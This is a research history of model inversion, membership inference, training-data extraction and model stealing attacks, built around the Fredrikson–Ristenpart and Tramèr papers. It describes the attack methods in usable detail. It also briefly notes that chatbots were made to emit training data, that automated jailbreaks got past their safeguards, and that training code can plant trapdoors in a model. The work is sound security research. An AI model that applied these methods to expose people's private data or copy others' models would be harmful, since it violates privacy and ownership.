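# The influence of Tom Ristenpart's model inversion and model stealing papers on later machine learning security research

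## The model inversion attacks of 2014 and 2015

Model inversion attacks use a machine learning model's outputs to work out something about a person, such as a genetic marker or the appearance of a face. Model stealing attacks copy a model by sending it queries. Thomas Ristenpart, a computer security researcher, co-wrote early papers on both. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz et al., 2014) showed that a model for dosing a blood thinner can reveal a patient's genes. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to survey answers and faces. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang et al., 2016) then showed that customers of an online prediction service could copy the model behind it.

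Each paper later won a Test of Time award, which conferences give to work of lasting influence. The USENIX Security Symposium honoured the 2014 paper in 2024, ten years after giving it the Best Paper award, according to SoS-VO's *CyLab Researchers Win Two 'Test of Time' Awards at USENIX 2024* (2024). The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security honoured the 2015 paper in 2025, and USENIX Security honoured the 2016 paper in August 2026. In the University of Toronto's announcement of the 2026 award, *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* (2026), Ristenpart says the paper mattered because so much research since then has dealt with deploying machine learning securely.

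In these papers, a model is a function that takes a list of features, such as a patient's age and weight or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. A training algorithm produces the model from training data, which consists of examples with known answers. By 2015 Microsoft, Google and smaller firms such as BigML let customers upload data, train a model and query it through a prediction API, an online interface that accepts inputs and returns predictions, usually for a fee. Many of these interfaces also returned a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the prediction was to be correct. Some owners allowed only queries (black-box access), while others let people download the model (white-box access).

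Hospitals and companies often publish or rent out a model while keeping its training data private. The 2014 and 2015 papers examined how much this protects that data.

### A genotype from a dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a risk of stroke, and too much causes bleeding. Part of the difference comes from variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so medical researchers built linear regression models that predict a patient's stable dose from genotype, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. Fredrikson and colleagues used data that an international consortium had gathered at 21 sites in nine countries. They trained a model on 2,644 patients and held back another 853 for validation.

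Their attack infers a patient's genotype from the patient's stable dose. The attacker knows this dose and some of the patient's background, can query the model, and has two kinds of statistics that studies commonly publish: how frequent each attribute is and how large the model's errors tend to be. The attacker completes the patient's record with one possible genotype, queries the model for a predicted dose, and compares it with the real dose. A smaller gap gives the genotype a higher weight. The attacker multiplies this weight by the genotype's frequency to get a score, repeats the process for each remaining genotype, and picks the one with the highest score. If other attributes are also missing, the attacker sums each genotype's scores over all possible combinations of the missing values.

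In a hypothetical example, a gene has three genotypes, the patient's known dose is 3.2, and the model's errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. The fit is then exp(−d²/2), where d is the gap between the predicted and known doses.

| Genotype | Frequency | Predicted dose | Fit to 3.2 | Frequency × fit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 0.198 | 0.099 | 20% |
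| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.726 | 0.290 | 60% |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.980 | 0.098 | 20% |

Genotype C fits the dose best, but four times as many people carry B, and an error of 0.8 is common for this model. The attacker therefore guesses B and should expect to be wrong about two times in five. Fredrikson and colleagues proved that no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average for an attacker who has only this information and assumes nothing about how the attributes are related. When the attributes depend strongly on one another, the attack may do badly because it ignores those relationships.

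The attack predicted the VKORC1 genotype correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model that the researchers trained directly on the data to predict the gene, which served as a rough ceiling for the attack, did only about 5 percentage points better. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing the most common genotype, which is right for 75% of patients. The directly trained model did no better either, so the failure was due to the limits of linear models rather than to the inversion.

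The attack exposed patients in the training data slightly more than other patients. It was 3 percentage points more accurate on VKORC1 for training patients than for validation patients, and a difference persisted over 100 re-divisions of the data. Most of the attacker's gain therefore applied equally to patients outside the training data, and critics later used this to object to the whole idea of model inversion.

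The researchers then tested the obvious remedy, differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes what a computation puts out. A randomised procedure K meets it at level ε if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 1, the probability of any outcome can shift by a factor of at most 2.7. At ε = 20, the bound is close to 500 million, which guarantees almost nothing. In practice, the procedure adds random noise during training, and more noise makes the model worse.

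Strictly, differential privacy hides whether someone's record was in the data, not that person's genotype. It still worked against this attack when the noise was heavy. With a private regression model at ε = 1, the attacker predicted VKORC1 only about 5 points better than guessing, while at ε = 20 the attack did nearly as well as against an unprotected model.

Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day clinical trial to measure how the noise would affect patients. One arm of virtual patients started on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, a second on a dose from the genetic model, and a third on a dose from a differentially private version of it. Every arm then received doctors' usual dose corrections. At ε of 5 or below, the private models raised the risk of death, stroke or bleeding to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed dose. Patients would therefore have been safer on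 the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data and so leaks none. The private models reduced risk only at ε of 20 or above, where they no longer protected patients' genetic data. These results come from simulated patients and cover only the two privacy mechanisms that the researchers tried, which were the best available for the purpose in 2014. The researchers suggested that where accuracy is vital and cannot be balanced with privacy, restricting access to the model may be better.

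### Survey answers and faces

The warfarin attack tries every possible value of the unknown attribute, which is feasible for three genotypes but not for a photograph. Even where it was feasible, the attack turned out to be weak. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues tried it on decision trees that BigML users had published. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions until each reaches the end of a branch, then predicts the most common answer among the training respondents who ended up there.

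One decision tree was trained on a survey of how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, which included a question about watching pornographic films. The attacker knew a person's other answers and tried to infer their answer to the sensitive question.

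On the second data set, about 60% of the attack's "yes" predictions were wrong. The attack had less information than it had for warfarin. A decision tree returns one of a few labels instead of a finely graded dose, and the black-box attacker knows only the overall error rates and how often each answer occurs, not which answers occur together.

BigML gave some of that information to anyone who downloaded a tree: for each branch, the number of training respondents who had followed it. The service used these counts to calculate its confidence scores. The new attack finds all the branches compatible with what the attacker knows about the target and uses their counts to weigh "yes" against "no". With this change, the attack produced no false positives in either survey.

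However, the attack missed most of the people who had given the sensitive answers. It identified 21% of those who admitted to infidelity, about 12 people in a sample of 332, and under 1% of those who had watched pornographic films, roughly 20 of some 2,900. An attacker could expose a few individuals with near certainty but learn little about the rest. Those few were in the training data. When the researchers trained their own trees on random halves of each survey, precision was far worse for the people left out. Taking part in these surveys therefore carried a clear risk of its own, unlike in the warfarin study.

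The researchers needed a different method for faces because there were too many possible images to try them all. An image in their database had about 10,300 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The database held 400 black-and-white photographs, ten for each of 40 people. The researchers used it to train three kinds of network to name the person in a picture: softmax regression, which has no hidden layers; a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer; and a stacked denoising autoencoder with two.

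The confidence score lets the attacker improve a guess step by step. The attacker chooses a name and begins with a blank image, which scores very low for that name. The attacker then uses gradient descent, the standard method for optimising a quantity in small steps, to calculate how to change each pixel so that the score rises slightly, makes the change, and repeats the calculation. After enough steps, the model confidently assigns the image to the chosen name. This took 1.4 seconds on average on softmax regression, about 21 minutes on the perceptron, and about 11 minutes on the autoencoder, which also needed extra filtering between steps to remove noise.

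Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the results. They saw a reconstructed face next to five real photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. For softmax regression, skilled workers (those who had done at least five of the tasks with at least 75% accuracy) picked the right person close to 95% of the time, and the average over all workers was above 80%. Overall accuracy was 75% when line-ups without the target were included. The two deeper models produced poorer pictures, with the perceptron giving a faint outline of the features and the autoencoder a blur. Workers still did at least twice as well as chance on these, where chance is just under 20% with six possible answers.

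These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker computes the gradient from the model itself. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing the pixels slightly and observing how the score changes, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. This took about a minute for softmax regression, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days for either of the deeper models.

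The black-box version also suggested a simple defence. If the service rounds its confidence scores, small changes to the input no longer affect them. When scores were rounded to the nearest 0.05, the attack produced an unrecognisable image, and when they were rounded to the nearest 0.1, it produced none. For decision trees, moving the sensitive question to the top of the tree cut the attack's accuracy to within a percentage point of guessing without harming the predictions. The researchers presented both defences as first explorations and had not tested whether an attacker could adapt to them. Rounding also doesn't protect against an attacker who has downloaded the model.

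### From blurred faces to generated ones

The 2015 method had an easy target in networks with at most two hidden layers, trained to recognise 40 people. Face recognition was already moving to much deeper networks, and the method failed on those. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran it against three deep networks trained on photographs of 1,000 people in *The Secret Revealer*. A separate classifier recognised the intended person in none or almost none of the results.

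The deep networks assigned the finished images to the right names, but the images were meaningless patterns. This happened because a vast number of pixel arrangements raise a deep network's score for a name without looking like a face, and a search that starts from nothing ends on one of them.

Zhang and colleagues solved this by restricting the search to faces. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public photographs of other people. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and a second network that learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. Training them against each other makes the generator's images more realistic. The attacker then adjusts the list of numbers instead of the pixels, looking for a face that looks real and also scores highly for the target's name. The attacker thus gets the general structure of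 a face from the public photographs and the target's distinguishing features from the attacked model.

The separate classifier now identified the right person out of 1,000 for 28% to 46% of the reconstructions, depending on the network, and had the right person among its top five predictions for 53% to 76%. As a control, the researchers generated faces from the public photographs without using the attacked model. None of those faces matched anyone, so the identifying detail must have come from the model.

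*The Secret Revealer* also bears on the dilemma of the warfarin study. It proves that, under its assumptions, the more a model's predictions depend on a sensitive feature, the more of that feature an inversion attack can recover, so accuracy brings some exposure. On a simpler task with handwritten digits, the new attack succeeded despite differential privacy, even at ε = 0.1, a far stricter setting than the one that had protected VKORC1. The noise conceals any single training image, but the attack recovers what a given digit generally looks like, which the model must still learn.

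Zhang and colleagues credit the 2014 paper with introducing model inversion and use the 2015 algorithm as their baseline, though they call its faces blurry and hardly recognisable. In *SoK*, a survey of attempts to reconstruct training data, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) name the 2015 face attack as the first of its kind and describe most of its successors as refinements of the same search. The search itself was less original. Researchers who wanted to understand what networks had learned were also generating images that strongly activate a network, and both papers note the resemblance. The survey lists one such technique, DeepDream, as an improvement on the face attack, although its inventors had no interest in privacy. Ristenpart and his co-authors gave the field the idea of treating this procedure as a threat to the people in the data.

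By 2025 researchers were reporting success rates above 90% against deep networks. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that many of these successes were false. Nearly all the studies had used the test from *The Secret Revealer*, in which a second classifier, trained on the same people, has to recognise the reconstruction. An image tuned until one network recognises it is often recognised by another with the same training, whether or not it resembles anyone. Such images were a more lifelike version of the meaningless patterns of 2019. Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, to judge whether each reconstruction showed the same person as a set of real photographs. In a check on real pictures, it had accepted 94% of true matches and rejected 96% of false ones. By this measure, the success rate stayed below 80% in all 27 set-ups,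 and for one well-known attack it fell from 91% to 28%. The standard test had accepted up to 99% of the reconstructions that did not show the right person.

Measured leakage can also be too low. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, pointed out that developers of defences usually test them against an attack with fixed settings. They changed the quantity that the attack optimises and made its steps ten times larger. On one face data set, measured leakage rose by a factor of between 1.16 and 6.59. The attack's success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against one defence, and from 82.3% to 96.9% against a model with no defence. The 2015 paper had left open whether an adapted attack could defeat its own rounding defence, and for many newer defences a small adaptation removes much of the benefit. However, these figures come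 from the kind of classifier that Ho and colleagues distrust, so 96.9% should not be read as the share of faces that a person would recognise. Smith and colleagues found that the choice of classifier could move the score for the same images from 43% to 90%.

The results are stronger when the attacker starts with more than a name. Dedicated face-recognition systems reduce each face to an embedding, a list of numbers used as a template for later comparison. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), faces rebuilt from such embeddings passed as the original person between 67% and 100% of the time, depending on the method. One of the methods, *DiffMI* (2025), replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many current image tools. *DiffMI* counts an attack as successful only if recognition systems not used in the search accept the face.

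An attack on a classifier, by contrast, recovers what the model associates with a label. Wen and colleagues report the criticism that this yields only a representative of each class, not the training data. That criticism is much weaker when each class is one person, as in the 2015 experiment, because the representative is then a portrait of that person. Even so, newer methods still do not reliably recover individual training examples. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, found that attacks recover a person's general appearance, but even the most advanced fail to recover many of the individual photographs used in training.

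## Membership inference and the extraction of training data

The warfarin attack that Fredrikson and colleagues published in 2014 worked almost as well on patients outside the training data as on those in it. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in a 2016 essay, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, that such an inference need not be a breach of privacy. If a gene changes how much warfarin people need, anyone who knows a patient's dose can work out something about that patient's genes, even if the patient refused to take part in the research.

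Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, accepted the objection. They attributed the problem to requiring that a model reveal nothing about a person beyond what people could have known without it, which no useful model can satisfy. A model that predicts well for new people also supports inferences about them, however carefully its owner handles the training records. Vitaly Shmatikov, a co-author, recommended McSherry's essay in lecture slides the following year. In 2021 experts on differential privacy responded to a working paper on the US census under a title that makes the same point, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

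The patient's genotype still gets out, and the patient may reasonably mind, but the harm does not come from taking part in the study.

### Testing for membership

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker needs some trace of the individual record, because a biological fact that holds for everyone doesn't distinguish members from non-members. Inferring membership can itself do harm. If all the training data came from patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

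The idea of membership inference came from genetics. Studies of a disease often publish how common each gene variant was among the patients. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's genome can compare it with these frequencies and with those of the general population. If the genome fits the patient group better over many variants, the person was probably in the study. Shokri and colleagues describe their problem as essentially the same, except that the attacker has access to a black-box model instead of published statistics. They cite the two inversion papers mainly to distinguish their work from them.

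Their attack works because models often respond differently to records from their training data, for instance with higher confidence scores. The attacker doesn't know what this difference looks like for a particular model, so they learn it from imitations of that model, called shadow models.

The attacker trains several shadow models on data similar to the target's, ideally through the same online service. The attacker then queries each shadow model with the records it was trained on and an equal number of other records, and labels the answers "in" or "out". The attacker trains another model on these labelled answers to tell the two kinds apart, then queries the target with the record in question and uses this model to classify the answer.

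An attacker without suitable data can make some by querying the target. The attacker starts with a random record, changes some of its features, keeps the change if the confidence score rises, and repeats. The 2015 face attack also worked by raising a confidence score, but here the synthetic records only have to be good enough to train an imitation of the target. Each record took 156 queries on average.

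Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models that they had trained through Google's and Amazon's services. They used equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing would be right half the time. One task was to sort shoppers into 100 types by what they had bought. The researchers measured precision, the share of records flagged as members that really were members. For the typical shopper type, it was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default setting. With purely synthetic data, overall precision against Google's model was still about 90%. Other tasks leaked much less, as the results for Google's models show:

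| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above or below $50,000 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shoppers, 2 types | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shoppers, 20 types | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shoppers, 50 types | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shoppers, 100 types | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital patients, 100 procedures | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

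An overfitted model does much better on its training data than on new data because it has learned peculiarities of its training records that do not recur elsewhere. Where this gap was tiny, the attack did no better than guessing. But the gap does not fully explain how much a model leaks. On the 100 shopper types, one of Amazon's models had a wider gap than Google's, about 50 percentage points against 34, and leaked less.

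Rounding confidence scores had blocked the face attack, but in these experiments, rounding them to one decimal place only cut the accuracy of membership inference on a shopping model from 92% to 89%. Even when the model returned just its top answer, the attack was right 66% of the time, because the model made different mistakes on members and non-members. Regularisation, a standard way of curbing overfitting by penalising large parameters, worked better. A moderate amount cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%, though too much ruined the hospital model.

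Shokri and colleagues also tried the 2015 inversion method on a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and trucks. The resulting images were unrecognisable, which fits the criticism that inversion recovers only an average of each class. The warfarin attack was slightly more accurate on training patients, but this difference could not serve as a membership test because measuring it requires already knowing who the training patients are.

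### Advantage and overfitting

Two of the inventors of model inversion, Matt Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, went on to work out how the two kinds of attack are related. With two colleagues, they defined a common way to measure them in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). The measure starts from a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or a fresh one from the general population, and the attacker has to say which it is. The attacker's membership advantage is

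advantage = Pr[attacker answers "member" | member] − Pr[attacker answers "member" | non-member],

or the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Random guessing scores 0, as does answering "member" every time, and a perfect attacker scores 1.

Suppose a model is right about 99% of its training records and 80% of new ones. An attacker who knows the correct answers can use a simple strategy, which is to say "member" whenever the model's prediction is right. This flags 99% of members and 80% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, which means being right 59.5% of the time in the coin-toss game. Yeom and colleagues proved that this strategy's advantage always equals the gap between the two accuracies, so any overfitted classifier leaks membership.

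The gap between a model's training and test accuracy is only a lower limit on how well a better attacker can do. On Google's model for 100 shopper types, an attacker who guesses that every correctly classified record was in the training data would have an advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.34. The precision and recall that Shokri and colleagues reported for their attack imply an advantage of about 0.9. On image networks, however, Yeom and colleagues found that their simple attack did almost as well as the shadow models, with far less computation.

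Yeom and colleagues proved that when a model is trained with ε-differential privacy, a membership inference attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, but above ε ≈ 0.69 it is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative, since the advantage can never exceed 1.

In the same paper, Fredrikson and Jha in effect answer McSherry. Their earlier work had compared the inversion attack with guesses made without the model. The new definition compares the attacker's accuracy on people in the training data with its accuracy on everyone else, because they thought the old measure did not isolate the risk to people in the data. Under the new definition, the warfarin attack's advantage on VKORC1 falls from as much as 22 percentage points to about 3. Yeom and colleagues used the narrower measure in their analysis and left the broader one for future work.

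When inversion is judged by the extra risk to people in the training data, a strong link between a feature and the prediction can lower that risk. If changing the genotype greatly changes the predicted dose, the attacker can infer anyone's genotype, and training patients are no worse off than other patients. Yeom and colleagues found that the extra risk is greatest when the feature's influence on the prediction and the amount of overfitting are in balance. They also proved that any attacker who can infer attributes better for members of the training set can infer membership, but had no similar result in the other direction. Inversion in this strict sense may therefore be harder than membership inference.

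### Training code that hides data in the model

Yeom and colleagues showed that a model can leak membership without overfitting, although overfitting is enough to cause a leak. In their construction, a malicious training program uses secret keys to generate made-up records from each real record and adds them to the training data. The finished model answers ordinary queries much as a normally trained model would. Anyone who holds the keys can take a person's record, calculate the made-up records that would go with it, and query the model with their inputs. If the model returns the matching made-up answers, the person's record was in the training data. Deep image networks had enough spare capacity for this to work with very little loss of accuracy.

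Ristenpart had studied a similar danger with Congzheng Song and Shmatikov, both of whom had worked on the membership paper. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) concerns a malicious provider that supplies training software to customers with private data. Yeom and colleagues explain that the customers cannot see how the software works, and that the provider later uses trapdoors in the finished model to recover information about the data. The attacker is therefore the supplier of the training code, whereas Ristenpart's earlier papers assumed an honest model owner and an outside attacker. Keeping the data on the customer's premises does not protect it once the provider can reach the model.

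### Extracting text word for word

Language models can store training data without anyone intending it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues showed this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) by inserting artificial secrets, called canaries, into training text and measuring how strongly the model favoured them afterwards. Models memorised rare details irrelevant to their task while their performance on new text was still improving, so stopping training before overfitting began did not prevent this.

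Canaries are artificial, and these models were small. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried to extract real training text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. Florian Tramèr was also the lead author of the 2016 model stealing paper. The three-stage attack needs only black-box access that includes the probabilities the model assigns to text.

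In the first step, the researchers had GPT-2 generate 200,000 passages in each of three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the opening words, and from short snippets of web pages. Each passage was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

The second stage is to rank the passages by how likely they are to come from the training data, which is a form of membership inference. The obvious measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds each next token easy to predict. For a passage of n tokens it is

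perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and for a perfectly memorised passage it would be close to 1. Unfortunately, it is also low for dull text, such as one phrase repeated over and over. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second yardstick, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or the file-compression program zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can hardly shrink is a good candidate. Among passages generated from an empty prompt, perplexity alone found 9 memorised passages in 100 candidates, and the comparison with zlib found 59.

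The last stage is to verify the candidates. The researchers took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations of three ways of generating text and six ways of ranking it. They searched the web for all 1,800, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorised, including 67 of the 100 from the best combination.

Much of the memorised text was harmless, such as news headlines and software licences. But 46 of the passages named individuals who were not in the news, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. One contained a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. The researchers also recovered an 87-character random string that appeared ten times in a single document. They examined only 1,800 of 600,000 passages, so there must be more memorised text than they found.

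A language model can memorize a few passages even when it is barely overfitted on average. GPT-2's average error on training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, and many people had taken such small gaps to mean that large language models do not leak training data. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorized more. In a test with web links that a single document repeated different numbers of times, the largest version reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without further hints.

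Carlini and colleagues distinguish their attack from model inversion, which also reconstructs training data but recovers only a fuzzy representative, such as a blurred face. Their attack recovers exact text, so it can expose a password or a social security number. They took the ranking step from membership inference and the way of measuring likelihood from *The Secret Sharer*. Tramèr's involvement is a personal link to Ristenpart's papers, but it is weak evidence that the ideas came from them, because the paper's list of contributions credits six of his colleagues with proposing the research question and him with helping to define memorisation, write the code and check the results.

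### Commercial models and whole books

GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, but companies now give their chatbots further training to make them helpful and safe. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that this training mostly hid leaks of training data rather than preventing them. Existing methods recovered gigabytes of training text from models without the further training. ChatGPT produced far less in ordinary use, but when the researchers found a way to make it depart from its usual chatbot style, it emitted training data at 150 times the normal rate.

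More recent work has tried to extract books rather than scattered passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers tested four commercial models on fourteen books. In most cases they recovered near-exact text from at least part of the first chapter, but later output often departed from the original. Continuing a book with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro typically cost less than a dollar. The researchers regard their results as a loose lower limit on extraction for these particular books, and they do not rank the models because the outcome depended on the settings of each run. According to the literature review in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), some models that anyone can download have memorised certain copyrighted books far more thoroughly than previously thought, in some cases almost completely.

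Researchers have also changed how they measure memorisation. A chatbot's output is partly random, so a passage that doesn't appear on the first attempt may appear on the hundredth. Newer measures therefore estimate how many queries an attacker would need. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average and has a 63% chance of success within the first 100. A test that tries each passage once would usually record this passage as safe.

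### Proving what a model was trained on

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks often flag records that only resemble a training record. This would weaken membership inference as evidence for authors and artists who sue AI companies and need to show that a model's training data included their work. If an auditor accused a company of using someone's data, the company could show that the same test also flags similar records that were never in its training set.

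*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), with Tramèr again a co-author, made a more general argument. A convincing test needs a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag a model that had not been trained on the book. Measuring that rate requires knowing how the same model would behave if its training data had left the book out. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what the data contained, and retraining a large model without one book is too expensive. Comparing the book with other books doesn't solve the problem, because they may differ in ways unrelated to membership.

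They suggest three kinds of evidence that avoid this difficulty: canaries, watermarks in the data, and extraction. An author might pick one of 1,000 equally plausible random strings and hide it in a text before publishing it. A model that never saw the text would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that string first. Extraction works for a similar reason, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long and distinctive passage by accident. But extraction helps only authors whose work the model has memorised, and failure to extract a text doesn't show that the company left it out of the training data.

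### Fredrikson's later work

Fredrikson's research also moved from demonstrating attacks to asking when they are possible. In 2016, he, Jha and other colleagues published a method for formally defining model inversion, which introduced the idea of influence that Yeom and colleagues later combined with overfitting. As a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, he then worked on adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep a model's answers correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. In 2023, a group including Fredrikson, Carlini and Nasr showed that automated methods could get past the safeguards of several leading chatbots. Fredrikson also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for such weaknesses and sells protection against them.

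## Model stealing, from prediction services to language models

Model inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction threaten the people whose data went into a model. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues examined model stealing, which threatens the model's owner. Google and BigML let customers charge other people for predictions, and Google set a minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries. Anyone who could rebuild the model from its predictions would no longer need to pay. Spammers can also study a copied spam filter to get past it, and a copy gives attackers white-box access, which makes model inversion work better.

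### Solving for the weights

The simplest target is logistic regression, which Amazon's service used for classification. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The attacker chose the input x and can see the score p, so only the weights w and the bias b are unknown. Rearranging the formula gives

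w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is a linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as their equations are independent of one another.

In an invented case with two features, three queries reveal the whole model:

| Input | Confidence score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | the bias is 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | the first weight is 1 |
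| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | the second weight is −2 |

Copying each two-class model that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's minimum price. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data, so a customer could have a service train a model on an enormous data set and then copy it with a few dozen queries.

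With more than two classes, or with a neural network, the equations are no longer linear. The attacker then searches for weights that reproduce the observed scores, much as in ordinary training. For a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that matched the original's answer on 99.96% of test inputs.

### Mapping a decision tree

This method fails on decision trees, because all inputs that reach the end of the same branch get the same score. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score to identify the branch. Suppose a tree sorts objects by size and colour, and the attacker asks about a red object of size 50. The attacker varies the size and sees the score change at 40 and at 60, then varies the colour and finds that only red keeps the score the same. This branch therefore holds red objects with sizes between 40 and 60. The inputs that changed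 the score lead to other branches, which the attacker explores in the same way until no new ones appear.

The method can miss a split when two branches share a score. Attackers could get around this on BigML because it accepted queries with features left blank, and the prediction stopped at the first split that needed a missing feature. An attacker could start with an empty query and map the tree from the top down. A tree trained on the steak survey from the 2015 inversion paper had 193 branches but only 28 distinct scores. The branch-by-branch attack matched the tree on 92% of test inputs, and the top-down attack matched it on all of them.

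The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on the live services. Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested.

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income survey | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
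| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents. For the income survey, the researchers first had to work out how Amazon grouped the model's numeric inputs into bins. They found the edges of the bins by looking for inputs at which the score jumped. Amazon had placed the bins according to the training data, so the edges also revealed how that data was distributed.

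### When the service returns only labels

All these attacks rely on confidence scores, so the obvious defence is to return only the predicted label. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had shown in 2005 how to reverse-engineer a linear classifier under this restriction. Their attacker searches along a line between two inputs for the point where the label flips, and enough of these points determine the boundary between the classes. Tramèr and colleagues credit this work and a longer tradition in learning theory. They say their own setting differs in that commercial services returned much more than labels, and the attacker is trying to copy a function that someone else wants to keep secret.

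On the researchers' two-class models, the Lowd–Meek attack took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. The researchers made a copy that was more than 99% faithful with 827 queries by training a rough copy, querying the service on the inputs for which the copy's predictions were least certain, and retraining. For small neural networks, about 108,000 queries gave 99.2% agreement on test data, and the researchers doubted that going further would be cheaper than simply paying for predictions.

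Other defences had mixed results. Rounding scores to two or three decimal places weakened the equation-solving attack, but the attack still did far better than those using labels alone. Rounding protected most of the classification trees better, because more branches then shared a score. Differential privacy does not address model stealing, because it protects the training records rather than the parameters. For example, a training program that sets every weight to zero regardless of its data is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover those weights.

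Nicolas Papernot and colleagues were also copying models by querying them at the time. One of them, Somesh Jha, had co-authored both inversion papers. The group wanted to craft inputs that would fool the original model, and a copy that agreed with it only about 80% of the time was good enough to do this. Tramèr and colleagues describe the two projects as concurrent, so neither group can take sole credit for the idea.

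### Inverting a stolen model

Tramèr and colleagues built directly on Ristenpart's earlier work with Fredrikson and colleagues, who had left open how to make their black-box face attack more efficient. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by first stealing the face-recognition model, then running the white-box attack on the copy.

The researchers used the 2015 paper's softmax model, which recognised 40 people. Reconstructing one face through an online service would take about 20,600 queries, or 24 minutes including network delays, and all 40 would take more than 800,000 queries and 16 hours. Stealing the model took 41,216 queries, about as many as reconstructing two faces directly. They had far fewer equations than unknowns, so the copy was approximate, but the faces reconstructed from it were visually indistinguishable from those obtained with the real model. The whole process took about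 11 hours, nearly all spent solving equations on the attacker's own computer.

Stealing some models directly exposes their training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, stores training examples among its parameters. The researchers recovered recognisable images of individual handwritten digits from one such model.

### Copying performance and copying exact outputs

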